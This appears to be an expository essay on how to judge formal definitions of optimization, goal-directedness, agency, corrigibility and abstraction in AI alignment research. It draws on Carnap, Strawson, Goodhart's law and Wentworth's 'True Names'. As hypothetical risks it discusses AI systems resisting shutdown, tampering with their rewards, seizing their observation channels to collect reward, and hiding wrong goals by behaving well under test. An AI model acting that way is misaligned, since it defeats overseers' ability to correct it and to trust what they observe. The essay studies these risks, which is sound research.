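# Judging new formal definitions of optimization, goal-directedness, agency, corrigibility and abstraction

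## Why alignment researchers write formal definitions

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue what their designers intend and stay open to correction when the designers have made a mistake. Much of the work is experimental, but some researchers write mathematics, and the main result of their papers is often a formula that defines what it means to optimize, have a goal, be an agent, accept correction, or summarize the world by an abstraction. The informal idea that each formula has to capture is its target concept.

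The usual argument for counting a definition as a finding, rather than a preliminary, starts with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, arguing that no mechanism could play the game. He reasoned that gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before, but neither a player's move nor the opponent's reply follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described what an ideal player would compute by using backtracking to search the tree of all possible continuations. The full tree is far too large for anyone to run that program, but Shannon's description refuted Poe's argument, and programmers now knew what their practical shortcuts were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*,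 use this story to explain what the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wanted to do for AI in general.

MIRI later called this aim "deconfusion", which Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, explains as being able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. Before Georg Cantor, even the best mathematicians talked nonsense about infinity. For example, if 8 plus infinity is infinity, subtracting infinity from both sides gives 8 = 0. Soares thinks safety arguments are in a similar state. Most people would agree that the Go program AlphaGo won't take over the world however much computing power it gets, since it reasons only about a Go board. But it is unclear what counts as reasoning about the real world. It can't require a correct model of physics, because ancient humans reasoned well enough without one. If it requires only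 some representation of reality, someone has to explain why a hunter-gatherer's thoughts about a forest full of spirits count and a representation of a chessboard doesn't. Until someone does, nobody can prove or check the claim that a system is safe because it does not reason about the real world.

Some people in the field doubt this argument. In *danger of suggestive terminology*, Alex Turner finds it odd that researchers say they fear "goal-directed optimizers", don't know exactly what those are, and so set out to define them. Perhaps the term itself gave rise to the fear. The chess example also makes the project look a little more promising than it is. Anyone could see at once that Shannon's tree described chess, because chess has written rules, but there are no such rules to check a definition of "optimizer" against. A proposed definition may therefore be exact and elegant but describe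 something else.

### Five target concepts

A system optimizes when it steers things toward outcomes that rank high by some standard. An engineer who tries one bottle cap after another until the bottle stops leaking is optimizing. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that the cap itself is not, even though it keeps the water in. The distinction matters to Hubinger and colleagues because a trained neural network might itself run a search, and by a standard other than the one its developers trained it on. Their toy example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may go to either, and its behavior in training is consistent with both. Unless developers can establish that a network contains no optimizer, they have to find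 out what objective it pursues internally before they rely on it in new conditions.

Goal-directedness is close to this, but it concerns prediction. Rohin Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* suggests that a system is goal-directed if, for some goal, you can predict what it will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve that goal. If a colleague goes out for coffee and finds the café closed, you expect her to try the one across the street. The same reasoning lies behind the worry that an AI system will resist being switched off, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A developer who accepts that a system is goal-directed has reason to guard its off switch even if the system has never touched it. The Alignment Forum's entry on *Goal-Directedness* adds that the concept might matter for deciding which kind of AI to try to align. Shah thinks "human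 well-being" should count as a goal but "follow exactly this policy" should not. Much of the difficulty in defining goal-directedness comes from that exclusion, since without it every system has the goal of doing whatever it does.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as something that acts as it does because of what it expects the action to bring about. A firm sets a price because it expects profit. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water perfectly, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. This definition bears on which part of an AI system a safety analyst should analyse. Suppose a program learned by trial and error and its developers then froze its parameters. If the effects of its actions changed, the frozen program would generally carry on as before, whereas the training process would have produced a different program. Kenton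 and colleagues therefore count the training process as the agent. An analyst who picks the wrong part can get the system's incentives wrong.

Corrigibility is the disposition of an AI system to accept, and not to undermine, correction or shutdown by its overseers. An apprentice electrician is corrigible in this sense if he stops work when the foreman tells him to and doesn't hide a botched socket to avoid being told. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, stress that this runs against the incentives of almost any system with a goal, since a system usually achieves less of its goal once it is switched off. Even informal descriptions of corrigibility differ. Nayebi (2026) says the system should remain amenable to correction, shutdown or modification. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe following a human overseer's instructions without "inappropriately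 influencing" the overseer, which leaves open what counts as inappropriate. The definition also matters to regulators. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how to halt AI systems that act on their own, concludes that where nobody can assure a stop from inside the agent, regulation has to rely on permissions and barriers outside it.

An abstraction is a summary that keeps the information relevant to some range of questions and drops the rest. A road map, for example, keeps junctions and distances and leaves out the trees. Soares and Fallenstein consider developers who want a machine to make diamond, and who specify diamond as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms. If the machine's model of the world is quantum-mechanical and has no labelled atoms, somebody has to work out which parts of that model correspond to diamond. Whether developers can safely write goals in human terms, or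 must translate them for each new model of the world, depends on how abstractions in one model relate to abstractions in another.

### The mathematics

A probability distribution assigns each possible outcome a number from 0 to 1, and the numbers add up to 1. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse on the middle square of three in a row. The cheese is on the right square with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1.

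A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for more preferred outcomes; the mouse gets 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability. There is ice on the floor, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. If it chooses right, its expected utility is

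$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7,$$

and if it chooses left, 0.3. A mouse that maximizes expected utility goes right.

Bits measure information. An outcome of probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so learning the result of a fair coin toss gives 1 bit, and learning which of eight equally likely boxes holds a prize gives 3.

A Markov decision process is a model of choice over many steps. It consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward at each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as it would one step earlier, so a reward of 1 at every step is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. In a *partially observable* process, the agent gets only clues to the state, as when a mouse smells cheese without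 seeing it.

Researchers need a precise definition of "corrigible" to state results such as a theorem in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025). The paper considers partially observable processes with a shutdown action, after which all rewards are 0, and a tampering action, which replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the highest ordinary reward. The theorem is that no single reward function of this kind, with an agent that maximizes its discounted sum, can meet all five of the corrigibility requirements taken from Soares and colleagues across that class of processes. For example, if ordinary steps give a reward of at most 1, the constant is 3 and the discount factor is 0.9, then honest work is worth at most 10, tampering is worth 27 from the next step on, and shutdown is worth 0. This arithmetic illustrates the problem but does not prove the theorem.

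A causal model is a graph of variables and the mechanisms linking them, and it can be used to compute the effects of interventions. For the mouse on the ice, the graph runs from choice to position to utility. If we intervene by placing the mouse on the left square, its choice no longer affects its position, and it gets the cheese with probability 0.1.

### Definition, measure and test

Researchers use "defining goal-directedness" for three different jobs, and a paper may do one of them well without touching the others.

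A definition in the strict sense settles whether a system qualifies. Kenton and colleagues propose that a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. If the cheese is moved so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1, and the mouse knows this, the expected utility of going right falls from 0.7 to 0.3, while that of going left rises from 0.3 to 0.7. A mouse that then switches to the left qualifies as an agent, but a clockwork mouse wound up to run right does not, even though the two behaved identically before the cheese was moved.

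A measure shows how goal-directed a system is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a system by how much better one can predict its choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. In the paper's example, a mouse knows which of two sides the cheese is on. It scores 1 bit if it always goes to the cheese, the most that a single two-way choice allows. It scores about 0.28 bits (0.19 in the natural-logarithm units the paper uses) if it goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, and 0 if it picks a side by tossing a coin.

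*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that all such numbers express only how well a formal model fits a system, so nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override whose safety argument rests on goal-directedness, replies that such a measure makes the interpretation explicit, relative to stated candidate goals, and that its argument needs nothing stronger. That seems right as far as it goes, but it concedes the first paper's main point. Someone who wants to know what goal a network actually has will get an answer only from among the goals they thought to include.

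A definition does not guarantee a test, which is a procedure that someone can run on a real system. *Defining optimization*, a page from a research group looking for a formal definition, reports that the field has not accepted one. It adds that even an exact definition could be one that nobody can apply in practice. The group therefore also wants workable methods, approximate if necessary, for estimating how strong an optimization process is and what it aims at.

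Some tests have no formal definition behind them. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, describes the Functional Intentionality Test of Chiappetta and Mahari, who took their account of intention from American case law and philosophy. Part of the test rates a system's purpose, starting at level 0 for purely reactive behaviour, and evaluators check whether a goal stays stable under ambiguity and under attempts to redirect it. The resulting levels serve as thresholds for managing risk. Evaluators can use this test now, unlike most of the mathematical definitions, but they can't use it to prove anything about a system they haven't evaluated.

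Good behaviour under test is also weaker evidence of the right goal than it looks. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a capable system with the wrong goal may behave well because doing so is useful to it. An evaluator therefore has to look inside the system, or vary its circumstances as with the mouse, and needs some idea of what would count as finding a goal in it.

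### A correct proof about the wrong property

A definition can be exact and still capture the wrong thing. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, John Wentworth imagines engineers who worry that a secure device leaks its internal signals by radio. They define "no leak" as zero correlation between the radio signal and the internal one, and design the device to meet that definition. An eavesdropper still recovers information by using more complicated statistics.

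A small version shows how this can happen. Let the internal signal be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the radio emit 0 when the internal signal is 0, and 1 otherwise. The correlation is zero, because the internal signal averages 0 and so does its product with the radio signal, where the −1 and the 1 cancel. This one-line proof is correct, yet an eavesdropper who hears a 0 knows the internal signal exactly, and one who hears a 1 knows it isn't 0. On average the radio reveals about 0.92 of the 1.58 bits in the internal signal.

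Wentworth instead defines "no leak" as zero mutual information, which means that hearing the radio gives, on average, exactly 0 bits of information about the internal signal. The device above fails this definition. If a device meets it, an eavesdropper can learn nothing about the internal signal from that channel, whatever statistical methods they use. Checking the algebra of the first proof would never have revealed the problem, because the mistake was in translating "no leak" into "zero correlation". A reviewer can only test that step in other ways, such as trying the definition on intuitive cases, looking for counterexamples, and seeing whether later work can use it.

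The same thing can happen with AI. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a universal measure of intelligence, which scores an agent by how much reward it collects across environments, where the reward is a function of what the agent observes. Soares and Fallenstein call this the type of formalization they are looking for. But they point out that the highest-scoring agents would probably be those that find clever ways to control their own observation channel and feed themselves observations that yield high reward, rather than those that bring about the state of the world the reward was supposed to track. This would be true even if Legg and Hutter's mathematics is entirely correct, because the score depends on the world only through what the agent observes.

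## Three tests of a formal definition

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the word "explication" for replacing an inexact concept with an exact one that serves the same purposes, and he thought about how to check such a replacement. He described explication most fully in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). One of his examples is warmth. People judge by touch whether one object is warmer than another, and physicists replaced that judgment with temperature, which anyone can read off a thermometer.

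### Carnap's four requirements

Before writing any formula, an author explicating a word explains, with examples, which uses of it she has in mind and which she doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, mentions the logician Alfred Tarski, who gave an exact definition of "true" as applied to sentences and did not try to cover uses such as "true friend". An author who skips this step can dismiss any later counterexample as a different sense of the word.

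Carnap then lists four requirements. The new concept should be similar to the old one, so that people can use it in most of the same cases, but he adds that "considerable differences are permitted", as when zoologists decided that whales are not fish. The new concept should also be exact, with explicit rules for its use. Exactness comes in degrees, and De Benedetto (2023) points out that Carnap understood it relative to a task. The concept should be fruitful, meaning that scientists can use it to state many laws, or logicians many theorems. It should also be simple, but simplicity matters only when choosing between candidates that do well on the other three requirements.

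*On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* (Pinder 2018) applies the four criteria to temperature. In most cases where one thing feels warmer than another, its temperature is higher. Thermometers supply the exact rules, temperature appears in the ideal gas law, and both the rules and the law are simple. Feeling and temperature only need to agree in most cases. On a winter morning a metal railing feels colder than the wooden bench beside it, although the two have the same temperature, and nobody concludes that the thermometer is wrong.

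### Does an exact substitute change the subject?

In 1963 P. F. Strawson objected that explication, which replaces an ordinary concept with an exact one, can't solve a philosophical problem about the ordinary concept. The exact concept may be excellent science, he said, but introducing it is "to change the subject". He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart.

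Pinder thinks most readers have taken Strawson's argument too crudely, and he reconstructs it with a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there seems to be no reason to say that only one of them is wrong, so perhaps the plate is neither. If we talk about temperature instead, the puzzle can't arise, because temperature doesn't have to match anybody's sensations. But Strawson also wanted to know what was wrong with the argument that the plate is neither, and why it looked convincing, and switching to temperature doesn't explain either.

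Carnap replied that natural language is like a pocketknife, useful for many purposes but too crude for some. He said nobody would accuse a bacteriologist who cuts very thin slices with a microtome of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife correctly. Patrick Maher, whom Pinder quotes, thinks the analogy fails because Strawson's problem was about the ordinary concept, whereas the bacteriologist's was never about the pocketknife. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap also replied that if a problem disappears once someone states it precisely, it may have come only from the imprecise wording.

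Alignment researchers are partly in the bacteriologist's position, because they don't need to keep the everyday word "goal". If an engineer found a quite different property that predicted which systems resist shutdown, she could use that instead. But the worry about shutdown comes from an argument in ordinary words, that a system with a goal has a reason to keep itself running. A proof that a network has no "goal" in a new formal sense answers the worry only if the argument still works when the formal sense replaces the ordinary one. Otherwise, Strawson's complaint applies in full.

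One can use an exact concept without discarding the ordinary one. Maher suggests proving something about the exact concept and then arguing that the same holds for the ordinary one, since the two have agreed in other cases. One can also translate the proof back into ordinary words and see whether it still looks sound. Pinder notes that Strawson's first complaint doesn't apply to this use, because it concerns replacing the ordinary concept and here both are kept. Strawson's second point, that the argument depends mostly on the remarks connecting the formula with the ordinary word, still applies. A reviewer therefore has as much reason to check the paragraph that introduces a formula as the proofs that follow it.

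### Squared correlation as a definition of information

A reviewer can test a definition by its fit to intuitive cases, its robustness to counterexamples, and its use in later work. The first test is Carnap's criterion of similarity, and the third is his criterion of fruitfulness. Robustness isn't on his list, but it amounts to similarity in cases the author didn't have in mind, often ones chosen to break the definition. Testing for it requires exactness, because someone defending a vague definition can always reinterpret it to avoid a counterexample. Requiring simplicity makes it harder to save a definition by adding an exception for each counterexample.

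Suppose the target concept is how much information one quantity, $Y$, gives about another, $X$, and the proposed definition is the square of their correlation coefficient. The definition fits the concept in three simple cases. The square is 0 if $X$ and $Y$ are independent, so that knowing one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. It is 1 if $Y$ is a copy of $X$. If $X$ is the temperature and $Y$ is the reading of a noisy thermometer, the square is between 0 and 1, and closer to 1 the less noise there is.

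The leaking radio breaks it. There $X$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and $Y = X^2$, and the squared correlation is 0, although $Y$ plainly says something about $X$. Mutual information, the measure that Claude Shannon proposed, is the uncertainty about $X$ minus the average uncertainty that remains once $Y$ is known. Three equally likely values carry $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. When $Y = 0$, nothing about $X$ remains uncertain. When $Y = 1$, which happens two-thirds of the time, $X$ may be −1 or 1, and that takes one more bit to settle. Hence

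$$I(X;Y) \approx 1.58 - \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 \approx 0.92 \text{ bits}.$$

An engineer could patch the first definition by also requiring that $X^2$ be uncorrelated with $Y$. That rules out this device, because its $X^2$ and $Y$ are identical and so have correlation 1. But a different device will get past the patch, and she will have to keep adding functions. If she finally requires every function of $X$ to be uncorrelated with every function of $Y$, she has required independence, which holds exactly when the mutual information is 0. In this case patching would have led to the better definition, but a reviewer who saw only the first five patches could not have known that.

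Mutual information also has counterexamples. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a large random number from its cryptographic hash. If we compute the 256-bit hashes of a random 256-bit number $X$ and of $X + 1$, and then delete $X$, the two hashes have nearly the maximum possible mutual information, because the first hash leaves only a few candidates for $X$ and so only a few for the second hash. But an observer would have to search through roughly $2^{256}$ numbers to find those candidates, so the first hash gives an observer with a real computer no usable information about the second.

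Mutual information measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could learn, so it is an upper limit on what anybody can learn. That may not be the concept the engineer started with. Modern encryption mostly relies on the difficulty of computation, so a rule requiring zero mutual information between the secret and the transmitted signal would forbid most of the ciphers people trust.

### Kinds of failure

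For the concept "gives information", the squared correlation produces a false negative when $Y = X^2$, because it excludes a case that belongs. Mutual information produces a false positive with the hashes if the observer's computing power is limited. If the target concept is "keeps the secret" instead, zero correlation produces a false positive by including a leaky device, and zero mutual information produces a false negative by excluding a good cipher. Two people who disagree about whether a definition is "too broad" can easily both be right if they haven't first agreed on the concept it should capture.

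The uses a definition suits also depend on the direction of its errors. Someone who certifies devices as secure by zero mutual information will reject some good ones, which costs money, while someone who uses zero correlation will approve some bad ones. If a developer uses a definition of corrigibility to decide whether to deploy a system, false positives are the dangerous errors. If an auditor uses a definition of "optimizer" to decide which networks to inspect more closely, false negatives are worse, and a fair number of false positives may be tolerable.

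A trivial definition is the extreme case of false positives. Suppose someone proposes that $Y$ gives information about $X$ whenever some curve predicts every measured $X$ from the corresponding $Y$. If no value of $Y$ occurs twice, such a curve always exists, because one can be drawn through any set of points with distinct $Y$ values. By this definition, phone numbers would give information about shoe sizes. A reviewer who tries the definition only on cases where $Y$ really does give information about $X$ will see it succeed every time, so the list of intuitive cases has to include some where the concept plainly doesn't apply.

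Requirements that each look harmless can also make a definition trivial when combined. The philosopher Carl Hempel showed this in 1945 for "evidence confirms a hypothesis". It seems reasonable that a hypothesis gets some confirmation when one of its consequences turns out to be true, and that whatever confirms a hypothesis confirms everything that follows from it. Consider the hypothesis that it rained today and the Moon is made of cheese. It follows that it rained today, so the rain confirms the hypothesis. It also follows that the Moon is made of cheese, so the rain confirms that too. By the same steps, any statement confirms any other.

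According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Carnap resolved the problem by separating two meanings of "confirms". Evidence may raise the probability of a hypothesis, or it may make the hypothesis probable, say above 0.5. Evidence that takes a hypothesis from 0.01 to 0.10 raises its probability without making it probable. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the hypothesis is still probable, but the evidence counted against it. The first of Hempel's two principles is plausible if "confirms" means raising the probability, and the second if it means making the hypothesis probable. The contradiction with common sense came from mixing the two meanings, as Carnap himself did in parts of the first edition of his book.

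A definition can also fail by restating a notion that people already have. For example, the condition "every function of $X$ is uncorrelated with every function of $Y$" is equivalent to independence, though it may look new and rather powerful. If an author presented it as a discovery about information, a reviewer should point out that it classifies every case the same way independence does. The proof of equivalence might still be worth having, since it connects two different ways of thinking, but the author can't claim to have captured something that the old definition missed. The quickest check is usually to apply both definitions to a few small examples and, if they always give the same answers, to try to prove that they must.

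### Requirements before formulas

An author can list the properties that any acceptable definition must have, called desiderata, and then prove which definitions have them. This makes it easier to identify what a critic disagrees with than defending a formula directly would, because anyone who disputes the result has to reject a particular requirement or find a mistake in the proof.

A good requirement can justify a choice in a definition that otherwise looks arbitrary. Variance measures the spread of a quantity by the average *squared* distance from the mean, rather than the average distance. The squaring makes sense if we require that the spreads of independent quantities add up, because the average distance fails this requirement. If a fair coin toss gives +1 or −1, the mean is 0 and both measures give a spread of 1. The total of two independent tosses is −2 or 2 with probability one quarter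 each, and 0 otherwise. Its variance is 2, the sum of the two variances, but its average distance from the mean is still 1. The difference also matters for sums of many independent copies of a quantity. The total approaches a bell curve whose shape depends only on the mean and the variance, so two quantities with the same average distance can give totals with quite different spreads.

The proof may show that no definition meets all the requirements. That is also a result, because people then have to decide which requirement to give up. Researchers have found such an impossibility for measures of optimization. If many definitions meet the requirements, the author has to choose among them.

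Wentworth compares the intuitive arguments for a formula to equations and the formula to a solution. He argues that arguments satisfied by many formulas give little reason to trust the one the author happened to pick, and he calls such a pick ad hoc. The concept people had in mind may correspond to a different formula, so the chosen one may lack other properties they expect of the concept. He thinks squared correlation is ad hoc in this sense and mutual information is not.

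The criticism of correlation is easy to check with the example $Y = X^2$. The table shows the result for three formulas that all give 0 for independent quantities and 1 for a copy.

| Formula | Independent | Copy | $Y = X^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared correlation of $X$ and $Y$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Squared correlation of $e^X$ and $e^Y$ | 0 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Mutual information divided by the uncertainty about $X$ | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |

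All three formulas meet the two requirements, but they disagree on an important case. The second formula gives 0.07 there, but the same trick can bring it to 0 in a different case. If $X$ is the logarithm of 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, repeating the trick with $e^X$ in place of $X$ makes the second formula 0 as well.

The argument for mutual information is that it equals the average number of bits a sender saves when the receiver already knows $Y$. Wentworth says that this leaves no freedom apart from a couple of approximations. They matter when the sender sends one value of $X$ by itself. The best code then uses 1 bit for one of the three values and 2 bits for each of the others, an average of 1.67. If the receiver knows $Y$, the sender needs 0.67, so the saving is exactly 1 bit. The mutual information is 0.92, which is the correct saving only for long runs of values that the sender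 encodes together. This doesn't make mutual information ad hoc, but the argument singles it out only for tasks that involve many messages and receivers with no limit on computation.

The supposedly ad hoc formula does better when the aim is to guess a number with the smallest average squared error. Suppose you pick a whole number from 1 to 10 at random. Learning whether it is even or odd gives 1 bit, and so does learning whether it is above 5, so the two clues have the same mutual information with the number. Without a clue, the best guess has an average squared error of 8.25. Knowing whether the number is even or odd reduces the error to 8, while knowing whether it is above 5 reduces it to 2. The squared correlation between the number and the clue is about 0.03 for even or odd and 0.76 for high or low, which are exactly the fractions by which the error falls.

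So uniqueness is not enough, since an argument can single out a formula that is wrong for the job. It isn't always necessary either. If the engineer only wants to ensure that nothing leaks to anyone, however powerful, they will approve the same devices whether they use mutual information, its square, or any other measure that is 0 exactly when $X$ and $Y$ are independent. Wentworth allows for something similar. He grants that an intuition may determine a whole family of formulas, as an equation can describe a circle instead of a point, and asks only that the family be the right one.

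Carnap would have gone further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he held that a concept has no correct explication, only ones more or less suitable for a purpose, and that several may exist side by side. In 1950 he still hoped to define a single measure of confirmation, but his later work dealt with ever larger classes of them. Even so, Wentworth's argument suggests a useful check on any new definition, which is to look for a second formula that fits everything the author has said in favour of the first. If the two formulas disagree on a case the definition is supposed to settle, the author's arguments are not enough to decide it.

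A uniqueness theorem needs the same treatment, because it is only as good as its requirements, and an author can choose those after the formula. Suppose someone adds to the two requirements above that the measure be 1 *only* when $Y$ is a straight-line function of $X$. Of the three formulas in the table, only squared correlation meets all three requirements. Nobody thinking about secrets would have asked for the new one, though it sounds technical and harmless, because $Y = e^X$ is not a straight-line function of $X$, yet anyone who sees $Y$ knows $X$ exactly.

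### When the tests conflict

A formal definition should be faithful to the concept it formalizes, but it should also reveal something people didn't know. These aims conflict, since a definition that agrees with intuition about every case may not teach us anything new. Some philosophers call this the paradox of adequate formalization. Carnap mostly favored discovery. Zoologists could say more about the animal kingdom once they stopped counting whales as fish, and he thought this justified departing from ordinary usage.

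This gives anyone defending a bad definition an excuse, because they can present every false positive as a discovery about the concept. Suppose a definition of agency includes thunderstorms, and its author replies that thunderstorms are agents and our intuitions are parochial. She may be right, as the zoologists were about whales. But the zoologists could also explain the old mistake. Whales live in the sea and are shaped like fish, even though they breathe air and suckle their young. Strawson's demand that one show *why* the puzzling argument seemed sound is useful here. Someone who overrules an intuitive case should explain what made it look different, and point to something people can now do because they classify it the new way. For thunderstorms, that could mean showing that some method for predicting agents also works on storms.

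The verdict "zero correlation means no information" can't meet that demand, because on any account a person who hears the radio and works out that the signal was 0 has learned something.

Robustness and use can also conflict. Mutual information stands up better to an eavesdropper than correlation does, but it is hard to estimate from data when quantities take many values, whereas correlation is easy to compute from two columns of figures. Correlation is still suitable for forecasting wheat prices, even though it would be a poor way to protect military messages. The choice is harder with AI systems. A measure of goal-directedness that developers can compute today may be good enough for a system that isn't trying to look harmless. But once developers train against the measure, or the system has reasons to hide something, their situation is more like that of the engineer with an eavesdropper.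 Wentworth uses the term "True Name" for a formula that keeps matching its target even under that kind of pressure.

### Real use and citation

Wentworth agrees that in the long run people find out whether a definition is robust by using it on many problems and proving theorems about it. He wants arguments for uniqueness because there are infinitely many candidates and nobody can wait for all of them to acquire a track record. That seems right, and a reviewer of a new paper can't wait either. When a definition does have a track record, the reviewer has to read it with some care, because papers can cite a definition without using it.

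A later result uses a definition if the result would fail, or lose its meaning, with another definition in its place. Consider a wire that carries 0s and 1s and flips each one with probability 0.1. Shannon proved that the highest rate for sending messages reliably through this wire is the largest possible mutual information between its input and output, which is 0.53 bits per symbol. The squared correlation between input and output is 0.64 when 0s and 1s are equally likely. If we replaced mutual information with squared correlation, the theorem would give a rate that no code can achieve. The ideal gas law depends on temperature in the same way. At constant volume, doubling the absolute temperature doubles the pressure, but we can't infer anything about the pressure from the gas feeling much warmer.

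An algorithm can also use a definition, and the choice of definition changes what it does. A program that chooses between asking "is it even?" and "is it above 5?" about the number from 1 to 10 will score the two equally if it uses mutual information, but will always ask the second if it uses squared correlation. The choice also affects measurements. The engineers who reported that a device leaks 0.92 bits would have reported something different if they had measured correlation.

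A paper has not used a definition of agency if it cites the definition in its introduction, as evidence that the concept now has a formal basis, but then classifies systems as agents by intuition. The rest of the paper would be the same if the cited formula were different or wrong. Ten such citations show only that people have heard of the definition. One theorem by someone outside the original group who needed the definition to prove it is better evidence of whether the definition works, and so is a failed attempt to use it that shows where it fails.

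Real use also supports a definition only for the purpose people used it for. The theorem in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, for instance, makes real use of its definition of a corrigible agent. It needs an exact list of requirements, because anyone who drops enough of them can satisfy the rest. But the proof would be just as valid if the list left out something that the overseers of a real system care about. Similarly, statisticians have relied on squared correlation for over a century, but almost none of them had to consider what an eavesdropper could learn, so their many uses of it don't show that it is the right definition of information.

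## Whether a definition must survive strong optimization

A True Name, in Wentworth's sense, has to keep matching its target while something powerful optimizes against it. Few definitions in any field meet that standard, and a reviewer who applied it everywhere would reject nearly every paper. Wentworth argues that alignment needs formulas with no mismatches between formula and target, because ordinary formulas have many and a capable AI system will find them.

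### The argument for True Names

*Why Agent Foundations?* starts from a deliberately naive plan where people label outcomes as good or bad and developers train an AI system to bring about the good ones. People sometimes label a bad outcome "good" because it looks good. Wentworth suggests that a system optimizing hard enough for the label might create a world that only looks good, perhaps with no living humans in it.

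The system doesn't have to intend any deception. Suppose it ranks a million options by a formula that is exactly right about all but one, and those options have true utilities between 0 and 10. The formula gives the remaining option 11, but its true utility is −1,000. The formula's average error is only about 0.001. A system that takes the best of ten random options has a 1 in 100,000 chance of picking the bad one, but a system that compares all million picks it every time.

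How much the first premise matters therefore depends on how widely the system searches. One reader of Wentworth's essay made the related point that we don't have to choose between alignment by luck and True Names, because nobody knows how strong the pressure on our safeguards will be. *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* argues, more extremely, that when strong goal-pursuits operate on everything, no constraint or conceptual scheme lasts unless it has to. The example of the million options shows that a maximizer will find an error in the formula it maximizes, but not that it will undo every safeguard its designers added.

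The second premise is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Such a measure is a proxy, something people measure or maximize in place of what they care about. Wentworth tells the story of a Soviet nail factory that made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded the number of nails, and nails more like lumps of steel when they rewarded weight. Before the rewards, planners could probably have used either figure to judge how well the factory was doing.

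The conclusion also requires that True Names exist and that nothing easier will suffice. Wentworth offers mutual information as evidence that they exist. He concedes that developers might stumble on a safe AI system without one, just as competitive markets and reputations gave people decent nails long before economists had a rigorous theory of either, and one-time pad encryption was obviously secure before anyone could prove it. But people also got markets and encryption wrong many times, sometimes disastrously, and Wentworth expects that a badly aligned system would look fine at first. He thinks that without a True Name, developers would have no way to know in time whether they had succeeded.

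### Errors of approximation and errors of generalization

Many people respond that every formula is an imperfect proxy, so Goodhart's law will defeat all of them. Wentworth's answer, which he gave in the comments, is that Goodhart problems are about generalization and not approximation. Let $u$ be the true utility function and $\hat u$ a proxy that is never more than 1 unit away from it. If $s^*$ is the option with the highest true utility and $\hat s$ the option with the highest proxy score, then

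$$u(\hat s) \ge \hat u(\hat s) - 1 \ge \hat u(s^*) - 1 \ge u(s^*) - 2.$$

The first and last steps hold because the proxy is never off by more than 1, and the middle step holds because $\hat s$ has the highest proxy score. Maximizing the proxy therefore gives an option worth at most 2 units less than the best one, however powerful the maximizer. The loss reaches 2 if, for example, the best option is worth 10, $\hat s$ is worth 8, and both have a proxy score of 9.

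Now suppose the proxy is exactly right on familiar cases, but we know nothing about how accurate it is elsewhere. The formula with a million options is an example, and the loss there can be 1,010 units. If the bad option were worth −1,000,000, the loss would be about a thousand times larger, but checking the familiar cases wouldn't reveal the difference.

This argument is correct, but its conclusion is easy to overstate. A loss of 2 units is small only relative to a larger range of utilities, and if all utilities lie between 0 and 2, the guarantee rules nothing out. Closeness everywhere is also sufficient for safety but not necessary. Neth's forthcoming philosophy paper, *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example in which $x$ and $y$ sum to at most 5, true utility is $x + 2y$, and the proxy is $y$ alone. The proxy is a poor estimate of true utility, since it scores the state $x = 5$,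 $y = 0$ at 0 when its true utility is 5. Yet if neither $x$ nor $y$ can be negative, the proxy and true utility are both highest at $x = 0$, $y = 5$, so maximizing the proxy does no harm.

Definitions that give a yes or no answer, as a definition of "agent" usually does, raise a further difficulty because they can't be slightly wrong about a given case. The nearest equivalent of a small error is a mistake about a borderline case where the answer hardly matters. If all of a definition's mistakes are like that, Wentworth's argument still applies. It doesn't apply to a definition of "corrigible" that is wrong about one system in a million if that system disables its off switch.

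### When maximizing a proxy does harm

After giving this harmless example, Neth spends the rest of the paper on how often ordinary proxies fail, using a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. In the model, the state of the world is a list of features, all of them good to have. True utility depends on all the features, while the proxy depends on only some. Every feature uses up part of a shared budget, and each has a minimum value.

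In this model, any process that reaches the proxy's maximum drives every feature the proxy ignores to its lowest value. If an ignored feature were above its minimum, lowering it would free resources to improve a feature the proxy counts, which would raise the score, so the proxy couldn't yet be at its maximum.

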